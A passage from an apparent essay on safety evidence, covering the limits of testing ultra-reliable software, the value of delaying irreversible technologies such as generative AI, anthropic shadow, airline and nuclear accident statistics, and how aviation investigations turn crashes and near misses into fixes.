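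Fixing faults as they appear doesn't get around this. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent trouble early on. The remaining faults are rarer, so removing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be sure it hasn't is to run the software for a long time again.

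The faults that remain may also be more severe. In *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, Epstein recalls working on software for the space shuttle's engines in 1991 with Herb Hecht, who found that the remaining failures in well-tested software come disproportionately from rare conditions and have more severe consequences. Epstein believes the same is true of chemical and nuclear plants but gives no accident data. More encouragingly, Hecht found that all the software that failed when three rare conditions coincided had also failed, perhaps less badly, when two did, so someone could have noticed a problem from the two-condition failures.

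Engineers sometimes hope to avoid the problem with redundancy. They have three teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority result. If the versions fail independently, three mediocre programs make one extremely reliable system. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli show how easily a shorter test could mislead. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took that as proof of independence would think the system over 300 times safer than it was. Wildavsky's condition that backups must fail independently is thus very hard to verify where it matters most.

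Public use of a mass product can provide enough hours of operation to measure very low failure rates. A billion phones running the same program accumulate ten billion hours in ten hours. But if the program fails once in ten billion hours, one of those phones will fail about every ten hours. This would matter little if the program were a music player. Before its large outage in January 1990, the telephone switching network in the United States had shown through its operating record that complex software could be very reliable.

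### What has to fill the gap

Since testing can't supply the confidence, Littlewood and Strigini conclude that it has to come from strong prior beliefs with a scientific basis. They examine the usual sources:

- **The developer's track record.** Suppose a method has produced an adequate system in ten projects out of ten. Starting from ignorance, the chance that the eleventh will also be adequate is 11 in 12, which is a long way from one in a billion.
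- **Simple designs that change a little at a time.** These help because people can understand them and reuse what they know, but software can change its behaviour abruptly after a tiny alteration.
- **Mathematical proof.** A proof can show that a program matches its specification. The specification may still be wrong about the world, and the proof may contain mistakes.

Combining these helps, but by less than Littlewood and Strigini think the most demanding uses require. They suggest a more practical approach, which is to design systems so that no piece of complex software has to be that reliable. Guidelines for British nuclear power stations at the time didn't allow claims that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers who needed greater reliability had to add a separate safety system. *Design for Validation* bases its method on the principle that a system's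 safety shouldn't depend on quantities nobody can measure. It reports that when Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which relies on digital flight controls, the authority's head of avionics admitted that it couldn't fully verify the software.

The aviation industry accepted in its guidance that nobody could measure software reliability at this level, and asked for good engineering practice and documentation. Some engineers think this was right, since people can deceive themselves with a number nobody can check. Littlewood and Strigini replied in 1993 that the requirement for the whole aircraft then rests on something unproven. The industry's defenders can fairly point out that airliners have become very safe anyway, but nobody knew they would when regulators certified them.

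In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought that their earlier message still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether the simulator was realistic and would recognise a wrong answer. They rejected the idea of one fixed limit for all software, and complained that twenty years of experience had gone largely unrecorded. For example, nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

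### Harm already committed

All these calculations assume that a disaster shows up at once. If harm is delayed, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than the number of users suggests. Suppose a product's users double in number every year and its harm takes five years to appear. Then 31 out of 32 users have had it for less than five years. Out of 3.2 million users, only 100,000 have had it long enough for the harm to appear.

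By the time anyone recognises such a harm, many more people have already taken the dose that will injure them. If use stops on the day of discovery, the number of cases that nobody can prevent any more is roughly

harm rate × new users per week × (latency + detection time)

with both times in weeks. Detection time here is how long it takes people to notice and trace the harm once it starts to appear. Take a product that harms 1 in 10,000 users and gains a million new users a week. It adds 100 future cases every week. With a latency of five years, and even if someone identifies the cause the moment the first case appears, about 26,000 people are already committed to the harm. With a latency of one week, the number is 100.

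Slower adoption reduces the number of people harmed because of latency. At 50,000 new users a week, a five-year latency leads to 1,300 people being harmed instead of 26,000. Slower adoption does much less to reduce the harm that occurs while investigators look for the cause. If they need 200 cases to identify it, they will have them after two weeks of fast adoption or forty weeks of slow adoption, with about 200 people harmed either way. A gradual release therefore protects people mainly against slow harms. Better reporting would do more against fast ones, because investigators would need fewer cases.

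The formula also assumes that people can stop using a product once they discover its danger. If the product stays in use, as most recalled cars do for a while, the total harm keeps growing.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why it can be sensible to delay something that looks worthwhile. If a decision is irreversible and better information is on its way, acting now gives up the chance to use that information, which is a loss even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

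In a simple example, a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that it is bad. If it is bad, people who adopt it at the start still get the first benefit but suffer a large loss in the second period, when nobody can withdraw it. The developer can release it now or wait one period while a test reveals whether it is bad.

Releasing now is worth 1 for the first period, plus a 90% chance of another 1, minus 10% of the loss. That comes to 1.4 if the loss is 5 and −1.1 if the loss is 30. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit, but the developer then releases the technology only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.9 however large the loss.

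| | Loss of 5 | Loss of 15 | Loss of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1.4 | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| Wait, and the test reveals the truth | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 0.4 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| Try it on 5% of users first | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column illustrates Arrow, Fisher and Henry's point. With a loss of 15, releasing now is worth more than never releasing, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is worth even more. With a loss of 10, releasing now and waiting are worth the same.

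If the test reveals nothing, waiting only loses the first benefit. Releasing now is then better if the loss would be 5 or 15, and if it would be 30 the developer should not release at all. People who call for a pause therefore need to say what they expect to learn during it. If people could withdraw the technology as soon as they discovered the fault, before the loss occurred, releasing now would be worth 1.9 and there would be no reason to wait.

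The fourth row covers the case where only use reveals the harm. A trial on 5% of users is worth 0.80 even when the loss is 30, because it limits the loss and still shows the developer whether the technology is harmful. This works only if the harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which fails when it spreads from users to everyone else, and if it appears during the trial, which fails when it has a long latency.

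Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to an economy deciding how quickly to adopt a new general-purpose technology such as generative AI. Each sector can keep the old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. The best policy is therefore to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and expand from there, usually slowly at first and then faster.

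How much a quiet period should reassure people depends on how soon a dangerous technology would have caused a disaster. Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous. If a dangerous technology would cause a disaster after ten years on average, thirty quiet years reduce that chance to about 0.6%. If it would take a century on average, the same thirty years reduce it only to 7.6%.

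Acemoglu and Lensman also find that, when damages are large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. A faster-improving technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and its long-run benefits are so large that a short delay sacrifices relatively little of them. Private firms would adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. A cruder option is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

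Their model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. They call this a simplification and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn from real use, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disrupted education and lost jobs as harms that are hard to assess without trying the technology in the real world.

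Gans seems right about harms like those, which depend on how millions of people behave. His argument is weaker for harms that experts could find in a laboratory, and weaker still where use is hard to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that education might be such a case, since schools may be unable to stop using chatbots even if they prove harmful to learning. The two models differ more on how information about harm arrives than on caution in general, and how it arrives probably varies from one harm to the next.

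### Disasters that leave no one to record them

If an event would probably have wiped out humanity's ancestors, any surviving observer would see a history without it, however common such events are. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who estimate risks directly from such a history will underestimate them. They applied this argument to hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

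If a catastrophe strikes half of a large group of Earth-like planets, and only one in ten of those keeps any observers, then out of every 100 planets, 50 escape it and 5 suffer it but still have observers. Observers will find the catastrophe in the past of 5 planets out of 55, or 9%, although it struck 50 of the original 100.

Critics doubt that this should change anyone's estimate. The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), denies that the historical record is biased in the way the 2010 paper claims. One reason to side with the critics is that survival is itself evidence. In a story by the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and survives. He couldn't have observed anything else, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

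Whether survival counts as evidence can make a large difference. Suppose people think it equally likely that a hazard has a 10% or a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year, and they survive for thirty years. The chance of surviving that long is 4% at the higher risk and 97% at the lower. If survival counts as evidence, their belief in the higher risk should fall from 50% to about 4%. If they take their survival for granted, it should stay at 50%. Philosophers still disagree about when people may treat their own existence as evidence, though the firing squad example makes it hard to accept that they never may.

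The dispute makes no practical difference for most technologies, because many people would survive even their worst accidents. Where it does matter, as with nuclear war, people can still count close calls. Suppose a military has had 20 close calls in thirty years and each had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in catastrophe. The yearly risk is then about 0.7%, a much more useful figure than the 9.5% upper limit implied by thirty years without a catastrophe. Survivorship would hardly distort the count, since 82% of histories with 20 such close calls would avoid catastrophe. The weak point is the 1 in 100 figure, which somebody has to estimate from how each incident unfolded.

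## Accident statistics for airlines, rockets and reactors

Most safety records are too short to support many conclusions. Airlines are an exception because they have carried billions of passengers since the 1960s, and enough of them died in accidents in the early decades for statisticians to measure how the risk changed.

### The airline record since 1968

Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor who has studied air safety for decades, measures it in deaths per passenger boarding. According to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, he prefers this measure because it shows how likely someone with a boarding pass is to die. Deaths per mile would make long flights look safer, since most crashes happen near take-off or landing and the miles in between add little danger. Barnett counts deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

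In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Barnett and his former student Jan Reig Torra extended the series to 2022.

| Period | Boardings per death, worldwide | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

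The risk fell by about 7% a year, halving every decade, and passengers in the last period were 39 times safer than those in the first. The last row covers only five years, so its smaller improvement still fits the trend.

Barnett and Reig Torra also sorted countries into three groups by safety record. The leading group includes the United States, the European Union, China and Japan, and the middle group includes India, Brazil, Turkey and South Africa. In each of these groups, about one passenger in 80 million died in 2018–22. In the rest of the world the risk was 36.5 times that of the leading group, or roughly 1 in 2.2 million, about the same as the worldwide risk around the late 1990s. Some of this gap results from sorting the countries by safety. The figures for the two safer groups also depend on very few crashes. Of the 153 passengers who died in those groups, 123 were on one China Eastern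 flight in 2022. Without that crash, the two groups' combined risk would have been about 1 in 400 million.

Publishing accident findings has not made flying equally safe everywhere, although an airline in a poor country can read about a crash in France as easily as Air France can. The death rate in the least safe group of countries fell by about half, but Barnett points out that these countries could in theory catch up faster by applying lessons that others have already learned. IT-Online's *Air is the safest way to travel* (2026) gives Africa's accident rate for 2025 as 7.86 per million flights, six times the world rate. Mark Searle, director of safety at the airlines' trade association IATA, doubts that the remedy is more rules. His *WSOC 2026 Speech* (October 2026) lists people, technology and standards as the parts of a safety system that have to work together. Cyprus Mail's *Rising satellite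 interference highlights need for tech backup in air travel* (2026) quotes him as saying that the next advance will come from applying existing standards consistently.

The newest figures are less encouraging than the long trend. According to IATA (2026), 394 people died on board airliners in 2025, against an average of 198 a year for 2021–25. Two crashes accounted for more than three quarters of the deaths. Searle said that the industry had gone from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights a decade ago to one per 5.6 million in 2025, but IATA's March release gives 5.6 million as the average for 2021–25. In 2025 alone, there were eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, or one per 4.8 million. The five-year average number of flights per fatal accident rose by a factor of 1.6 in nine years, which is slower than a halving of the accident rate every decade.

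IATA also publishes a fatality risk, which counts a crash that kills half the people on board as half a crash. It was 0.12 per million flights for both 2021–25 and 2016–25, so it was no better in the second half of that decade than in the first. A decade is too short to tell whether this is a pause in the long improvement or a run of bad luck.

Accident totals also depend on counting rules. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, counted 85 accidents in 2025, while IATA counted 51. The Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Авиапроисшествий стало меньше, но количество погибших выросло* (2026) reports that ICAO's rate of air disasters fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures, although IATA counted one more fatal accident than the year before.

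### Whether American flying is becoming less safe

On 12 November 2026 *The New York Times Magazine* published "Is Air Travel Getting Less Safe?" by James Fallows, a journalist and private pilot. He accepted that US flying was still phenomenally safe by every statistical measure, but argued that the foundations of that record might be weakening. In *Pay Attention to What Happened in Newark*, Fallows (2025) had already told readers to worry that a golden age was ending, though not about tomorrow's flight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, rebuked the magazine on the day the 2026 article appeared. The board called aviation "incredibly safe" and accused Fallows of distorting its answers to malign the President, according to *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* (Daleo, 2026).

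No major US passenger airline had a fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. Then an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chair, called it the deadliest US aviation disaster since November 2001. One such crash in almost eighteen years is consistent with an underlying average anywhere from one every four years to one every three centuries, so crash counts can't show whether the risk has recently doubled or halved.

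Daleo compares accident rates for all civil flying, which fell from 6.6 per 100,000 flight hours in 2010 to 4.5 in 2024. Most of those accidents involve small private aircraft, so they say little about airliners. Runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be, are more relevant. On NPR's *Pilot and journalist says fault lines beginning to show*, Fallows said that the most serious kinds had been rising for a year and a half. Daleo gives the counts:

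| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 | 18 | 22 | 7 | 14 | 10 |

Fallows is right if the comparison starts in 2024, but that was an unusually good year, and 2024 and 2025 were both below every year from 2020 to 2023. The counts, seven and fourteen, are also so small that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five even if the underlying risk had been the same in both years.

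The rest of Fallows's case concerns the system's ability to learn. He cites the gutting of federal advisory panels and the firing of hundreds of staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A review by the US National Academies, published six days after his article, partly supports him. According to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026), the review found that the FAA and the Army had not done enough about recurring collision risks before the Potomac crash, and that some of the weaknesses persist. Fallows told NPR that nobody would know for a while which lessons the system had learned. The statistics don't show that flying has become more dangerous, but they would probably look much the same in the first years of a decline in safety.

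### Rival explanations for the fall

Barnett and Reig Torra mainly measured the fall in airline passengers' risk of death. Barnett suggests that possible causes include better technology such as collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of agencies such as the FAA and the NTSB. At least at first sight, several of the usual explanations have little to do with open exposure.

Jet engines fail less often than the piston engines they replaced, and jet aircraft cruise above much of the weather. This helps explain why flying became safer around 1960. But large airlines had mostly switched to jets before Barnett's series begins, so the switch explains less of the improvement since then.

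A pilot can practise an engine fire in a simulator without endangering anyone, much as the Wrights tested their glider by flying it as a kite. But many of the emergencies pilots practise come from accident reports, so simulator training is partly a way to teach pilots what was learned from crashes.

Some safety rules came from engineers' calculations, but others followed directly from crashes, as after the 1956 Grand Canyon collision. Regulation and learning from accidents are therefore only partly separate explanations for improved safety.

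Wealth could help explain the poor record of the least safe group, since rich countries can afford newer aircraft, better radar and more inspectors. But India and the Philippines, though far poorer than the United States, are in the middle group, whose death rate in 2018–22 was about the same as the leading group's. Wealth seems to matter less than what a country does with it, although five years is a short period and an Air India crash killed 241 people on board in 2025.

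Comparing companies can help separate these explanations, which a worldwide trend can't do. In any given year, airlines in one country can buy the same aircraft and must follow the same rules, but they have had different accidents.

### Learning from one's own failures and from other people's

In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan studied how US airlines' earlier accidents and lesser incidents affected their later mishap rates, using data from 1983 to 1997 and allowing for other influences. Airlines whose earlier mishaps had varied causes improved more than those whose mishaps were alike. Haunschild and Sullivan think that a varied record pushes a company beyond easy answers such as blaming the pilot. Variety mainly helped specialist airlines, those with a narrow range of operations, while generalist airlines improved with other companies' experience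 and general advances in technology.

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit, comparing how much past successes and past failures improved each organisation's later launches. Failures led to more improvement, and the knowledge gained from them faded more slowly. A plausible reason is that a failed launch forces a search for the cause, whereas a successful one can hide a fault that happened not to matter. Rockets also meet most of the conditions for trial and error, because a failure is obvious within minutes, engineers have recorded measurements to study, and usually nobody is on board.

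Coal mine disasters are a harder test because they are rare and kill many people at once. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, found that American mines learned from both their own disasters and those at other mines how to prevent more. Learning from other mines matters most here, because otherwise each mine would have to suffer a disaster before it could learn from one.

Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) found the same for airlines in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, which covered 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses, but only when the danger was obvious. GM's staff similarly missed a danger when they treated stalling cars as an inconvenience.

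*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 operations over ten years as they took up a new technique. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes. One explanation is that people blame their own failures on bad luck and other people's failures on the person involved. If so, surgeons may gain more from reading about a colleague's mistake than from making it themselves, which is a reason to publish failures.

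Studies of a firm's own failures can find learning where there is none. Suppose an airline has four accidents in ten years, scattered by chance. Once three have happened, only one is left, so a researcher who compares the airline with its own ten-year average will see it improve after its accidents. In studies of other firms' failures, the industry's total of past failures can only grow, so it rises as engines and radar improve, and researchers can mistake the effect of better equipment for learning. Researchers try to correct for both problems, but the direction of the effects they find is more reliable than the size. The near-miss result is harder to attribute to a general improvement in technology, which should have made both kinds of near miss look useful.

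### Nuclear accidents

All these studies measure how often things go wrong, but in nuclear power the frequency and severity of accidents have followed different trends. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 175 accidents and lesser incidents at nuclear facilities and estimated the cost of each. Accidents costing more than $20 million became rarer from the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl in 1986. Their rate settled at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one a year worldwide. The median cost of an accident also fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island.

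By those measures the industry had learned. But the costs after Three Mile Island were also heavy-tailed, which means that a few very large events dominate the total. Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima accident together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Wheatley and his colleagues found that a Pareto distribution fits the larger costs well. In this distribution, the chance that an accident costing at least m will cost more than x is

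(m/x)^α

and they put α at 0.5 to 0.6. Of all the accidents that cost more than a given amount, between a quarter and a third will then cost more than ten times that amount. If α were 2, it would be one in a hundred. When α is below 1, the average cost never settles down either. It keeps jumping as larger accidents arrive, so the average of past accidents is a poor guide to the future.

Leaving aside any improvements since Fukushima, they estimated even odds of another accident at least as costly within 60 to 150 years.

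The details are open to doubt, partly because no complete official list of nuclear accidents and their costs exists, so the three researchers had to assemble one. Small accidents are easier to miss than large ones, particularly in secretive countries, and missing them exaggerates the share of large accidents. Cost also depends on how a government responds. Much of Fukushima's cost came from evacuation, clean-up and compensation, and a government that moved fewer people would have recorded a lower cost for the same release of radiation. Wheatley and his colleagues partly answer the objection about cost, because they found the same runaway pattern of extreme events in the amounts of radiation released.

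The claim that the tail appeared after Three Mile Island is weaker, since it rests heavily on two events, Chernobyl and Fukushima. A heavy tail can't be observed until a very large accident happens, so the risk may have existed before Three Mile Island. Chernobyl's reactor was also a Soviet type that Western countries never built for their own power stations, so the accident is doubtful evidence about Western reactors. The finding that the largest accidents dominate total costs is much more secure. If Chernobyl and Fukushima had each cost half as much, together they would still have cost more than twice as much as everything else on the list combined.

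### Why the accident rate says little about the worst accident

Small accidents and enormous ones can have different causes. Replacing a type of valve that often leaks will reduce the number of accidents at a power station, but it will not stop a flood from disabling every backup at once. Small accidents are so much more common that they determine nearly all of the accident rate, so an industry can lower its rate for decades by fixing their causes while the chance of its worst accident stays the same.

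The worst accidents can become more likely even as the total number falls. Suppose safety work halves the number of accidents costing more than $20 million, but the remaining ones are more likely to escalate, so that α falls from 1.5 to 0.5. Accidents costing more than $20 billion would then become 500 times as frequent. A regulator who tracked only the number of accidents would conclude that the work had succeeded.

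The accident rate reflects most of the risk of airline travel, because the number of people on board limits how many a crash can kill. The deadliest accident in aviation, a collision between two jumbo jets at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Because no airline accident can be much worse than that, the industry can learn a great deal from its ordinary crashes.

That limit applies only to crashes, and aircraft can do harm in other ways. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed far more people on the ground than on the planes. Barnett and Reig Torra separately estimated that about 4,760 people worldwide died between March 2020 and December 2022 because Covid-19 had spread on aircraft, nearly five times the on-board deaths that IATA counted from 2021 to 2025. Most of them were probably never on the plane, since the researchers estimated that most of those who died in the United States had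 caught the disease from someone infected on a flight.

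## How aviation investigations turn accidents and near misses into fixes

Airlines can learn a great deal from ordinary crashes, but a falling death rate doesn't show how one crash leads to repairs on other aircraft. Investigators, regulators and manufacturers have to make that happen, and they sometimes fail even after receiving a warning.

### From wreckage to a compulsory repair

Crash investigators begin with the wreckage and two recorders. The flight data recorder logs measurements such as speed, height and engine power, and the cockpit voice recorder captures sound there. When a UPS cargo plane crashed on take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2025, its flight data were normal until about 20 seconds before the recording ended. Then the left engine's readings became unreliable and a fire warning for that engine came on. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative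 Update*, airport cameras filmed the engine coming off the wing.

Under international rules, the country where a crash happened leads the investigation, and the purpose is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. In the United States the NTSB investigates and the FAA regulates. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1975, so its staff can criticise the regulator without criticising their own bosses. The board used that freedom in its investigation of the 2025 Potomac collision, when it heavily faulted the FAA. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the FAA had repeatedly failed to provide information, even after agreeing to.

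The board also depends on the companies it is investigating, because they know the machines best. Boeing, UPS, the engine maker and two unions are taking part in the Louisville investigation. Firms with a lot to lose therefore work closely with the evidence. The board publishes its evidence as well as its conclusions, so outsiders can check whether it has been too lenient with the companies.

The NTSB can't order changes, but it publishes recommendations and publicly grades the responses. In March 2025 it asked the FAA to close part of a helicopter route whenever airliners were using a particular runway. The FAA removed that part of the route altogether, and the board marked the recommendation "Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action".

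Only the regulator can make a repair compulsory, by issuing an airworthiness directive, a legal order to inspect or repair every aircraft of a type by a set date or stop flying it. A manufacturer's service letter is only advice. Car recalls are also weaker than directives, because an owner can ignore one for years and keep driving.

### The Comet crashes of 1954

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets while engineers looked for the cause. They didn't find it, so they made dozens of changes to guard against every cause they could think of, especially engine fires. Flights resumed on 23 March, but the changes had not corrected the actual fault, and on 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing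 21 people.

The Comets carried no flight recorders, so the investigators had to work from wreckage and bodies. The Royal Navy raised much of the Elba aircraft from the seabed. An Italian pathologist found that the victims' lungs had burst, which suggested that the cabin had lost pressure suddenly. At the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, engineers put a whole Comet into a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. They used water because it barely compresses. When the cabin failed, it split instead of exploding as it would have if filled with air, so the engineers could see where the crack had begun.

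The cabin failed near the corner of a window after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including 1,230 real ones. The Elba aircraft had made about 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft about 900. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads slowly make a crack grow, even though the metal could easily bear any one of them.

De Havilland had tested a section of cabin for fatigue in its laboratory, and it survived about 18,000 pressure cycles, far more than the number of flights the crashed aircraft had made. But the company had first checked the strength of that section by raising the pressure to about twice the normal level, which stretched the metal around the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. The cabins that de Havilland sold had gone through a much milder check and lacked this protection, so running the test for longer wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

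The Comet is therefore better evidence for learning from public use than the GM ignition switch, because de Havilland tested carefully and still missed the fault. But the test that explained the crashes was done on the ground, and de Havilland could have run it before the plane carried passengers. The company learned only from the crashes that its first test had been misleading.

A public inquiry published its findings on the Comet's failure in February 1955. De Havilland redesigned the aircraft with a stronger cabin, and it returned to passenger service in October 1958, the same month the Boeing 707 entered service. Boeing had read about the Comet's failure more than three years before then, and De Havilland never recovered its lead. The case is close to Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice, in which one part of a system fails and the others learn from it. The lesson spread because the inquiry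 made it public.

### TWA Flight 514 and the warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 was descending through cloud towards Washington's Dulles airport when it hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The controller had cleared the crew to approach while they were still more than 40 miles out. They thought this allowed them to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, the first height on their approach chart, which left almost no room above the ridge ahead. The controller expected them to avoid the high ground on their own until they reached the part of the route that the chart covered.

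About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported it to a safety programme that United had recently started, and within weeks the airline had traced the cause and warned its own pilots, at almost no cost. But United had no established way to tell TWA.

The FAA then changed its rules to require pilots cleared for an approach to stay at their last assigned altitude until they reach a charted part of the route. It also required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are getting too close to the ground. These changes addressed one misunderstanding and one kind of crash. To catch other problems before anyone died, the industry needed a way for pilots at one airline to warn pilots at all the others.

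The FAA tried to collect reports of mistakes and near misses itself, but failed because few pilots will admit a mistake to the agency that can take away their licence. NASA, which knew a lot about aviation and had no power to punish anyone, took over in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot who files a report writes their name on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the pilot with questions. Then they remove the strip, stamp it with the date and send it back to the pilot, so NASA keeps no record of who wrote the report. If a report describes an urgent danger, the analysts alert the FAA or the airport. Reports also go into a database that anyone can search, with identifying details removed.

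The pilot can use the returned strip as proof of filing to claim limited immunity. If the FAA finds out about the mistake some other way, it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence, as long as the pilot filed within ten days, broke the rule by accident, and has had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or incidents that show the pilot isn't competent to fly.

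People who report mistakes need both confidentiality and immunity because each protects them where the other doesn't. Confidentiality protects a pilot from people who would learn of the mistake only from the report, such as an employer, but it doesn't help if a controller has already seen the aircraft at the wrong height on radar. Immunity helps in that case, but it binds only the FAA. An airline could still fire a pilot whose name came out, and a passenger could still sue. Immunity is limited so that people can't use the scheme to break rules freely. A pilot who deliberately flies too low over a friend's house, for example, gets no immunity for reporting it.

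Voluntary reports are a poor basis for statistics. Pilots may file more when the scheme gets publicity or when they think they need the immunity, so an increase in reports doesn't necessarily mean that flying has become more dangerous. The reports are more useful for identifying hazards and understanding how they work.

### Pooling data across the industry

Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, told a safety meeting in November 2026 that accidents had almost become normal in the 1990s, and that government and industry decided they had to work together. AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) reports that he considered legal protection essential because companies needed to know that the government wouldn't use their own data to punish them.

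Airlines, unions and government formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997. Its analysts studied past crashes, listed measures that might have prevented each one, and ranked those measures by how much risk they would remove. Members then adopted the chosen measures, mostly without waiting for new regulations. A later programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), pools pilots' reports and recordings from routine flights so analysts can look for dangerous patterns across airlines.

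The team set out to cut the risk of dying on a US airline by 80% in ten years, and later reported that it had done so. The risk did fall a great deal, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to the team. The baseline included 1996, when two crashes killed 340 people, so the next decade would probably have looked better anyway. Aircraft also gained better warnings of high ground over the same years. Worldwide, the risk of death per boarding roughly halved between 1988–97 and 1998–2007, and many of those flights were beyond the team's reach. The team may still have had a large effect, and the best evidence for this is that each of its measures addressed a cause investigators had found in real crashes.

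### The Boeing 737 MAX

Some of the worst recent accidents happened even though people inside the system had the information they needed to prevent them. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both cases a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down when the sensor indicates that the nose is too high. MCAS read only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

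In a simulator test in 2012, six years before the first crash, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and called the result catastrophic. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing didn't tell the FAA. It kept assuming that airline pilots would react quickly, and that they didn't need special training or even to know that MCAS existed. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each aircraft if Southwest's pilots couldn't switch freely between the MAX and the older model.

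The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had a near miss with the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the motor that was forcing the nose down and landed safely. They reported faulty instruments to the mechanics, but not the nose-down movements or how they had stopped them. The crew on the fatal flight had less warning than United's pilots had in 1974.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life of about 45 years if Boeing left MCAS unchanged, according to Good Morning America. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. It had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and Boeing was working on new software. In February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety described the crash to members of Congress as a "one off" and blamed poor flying.

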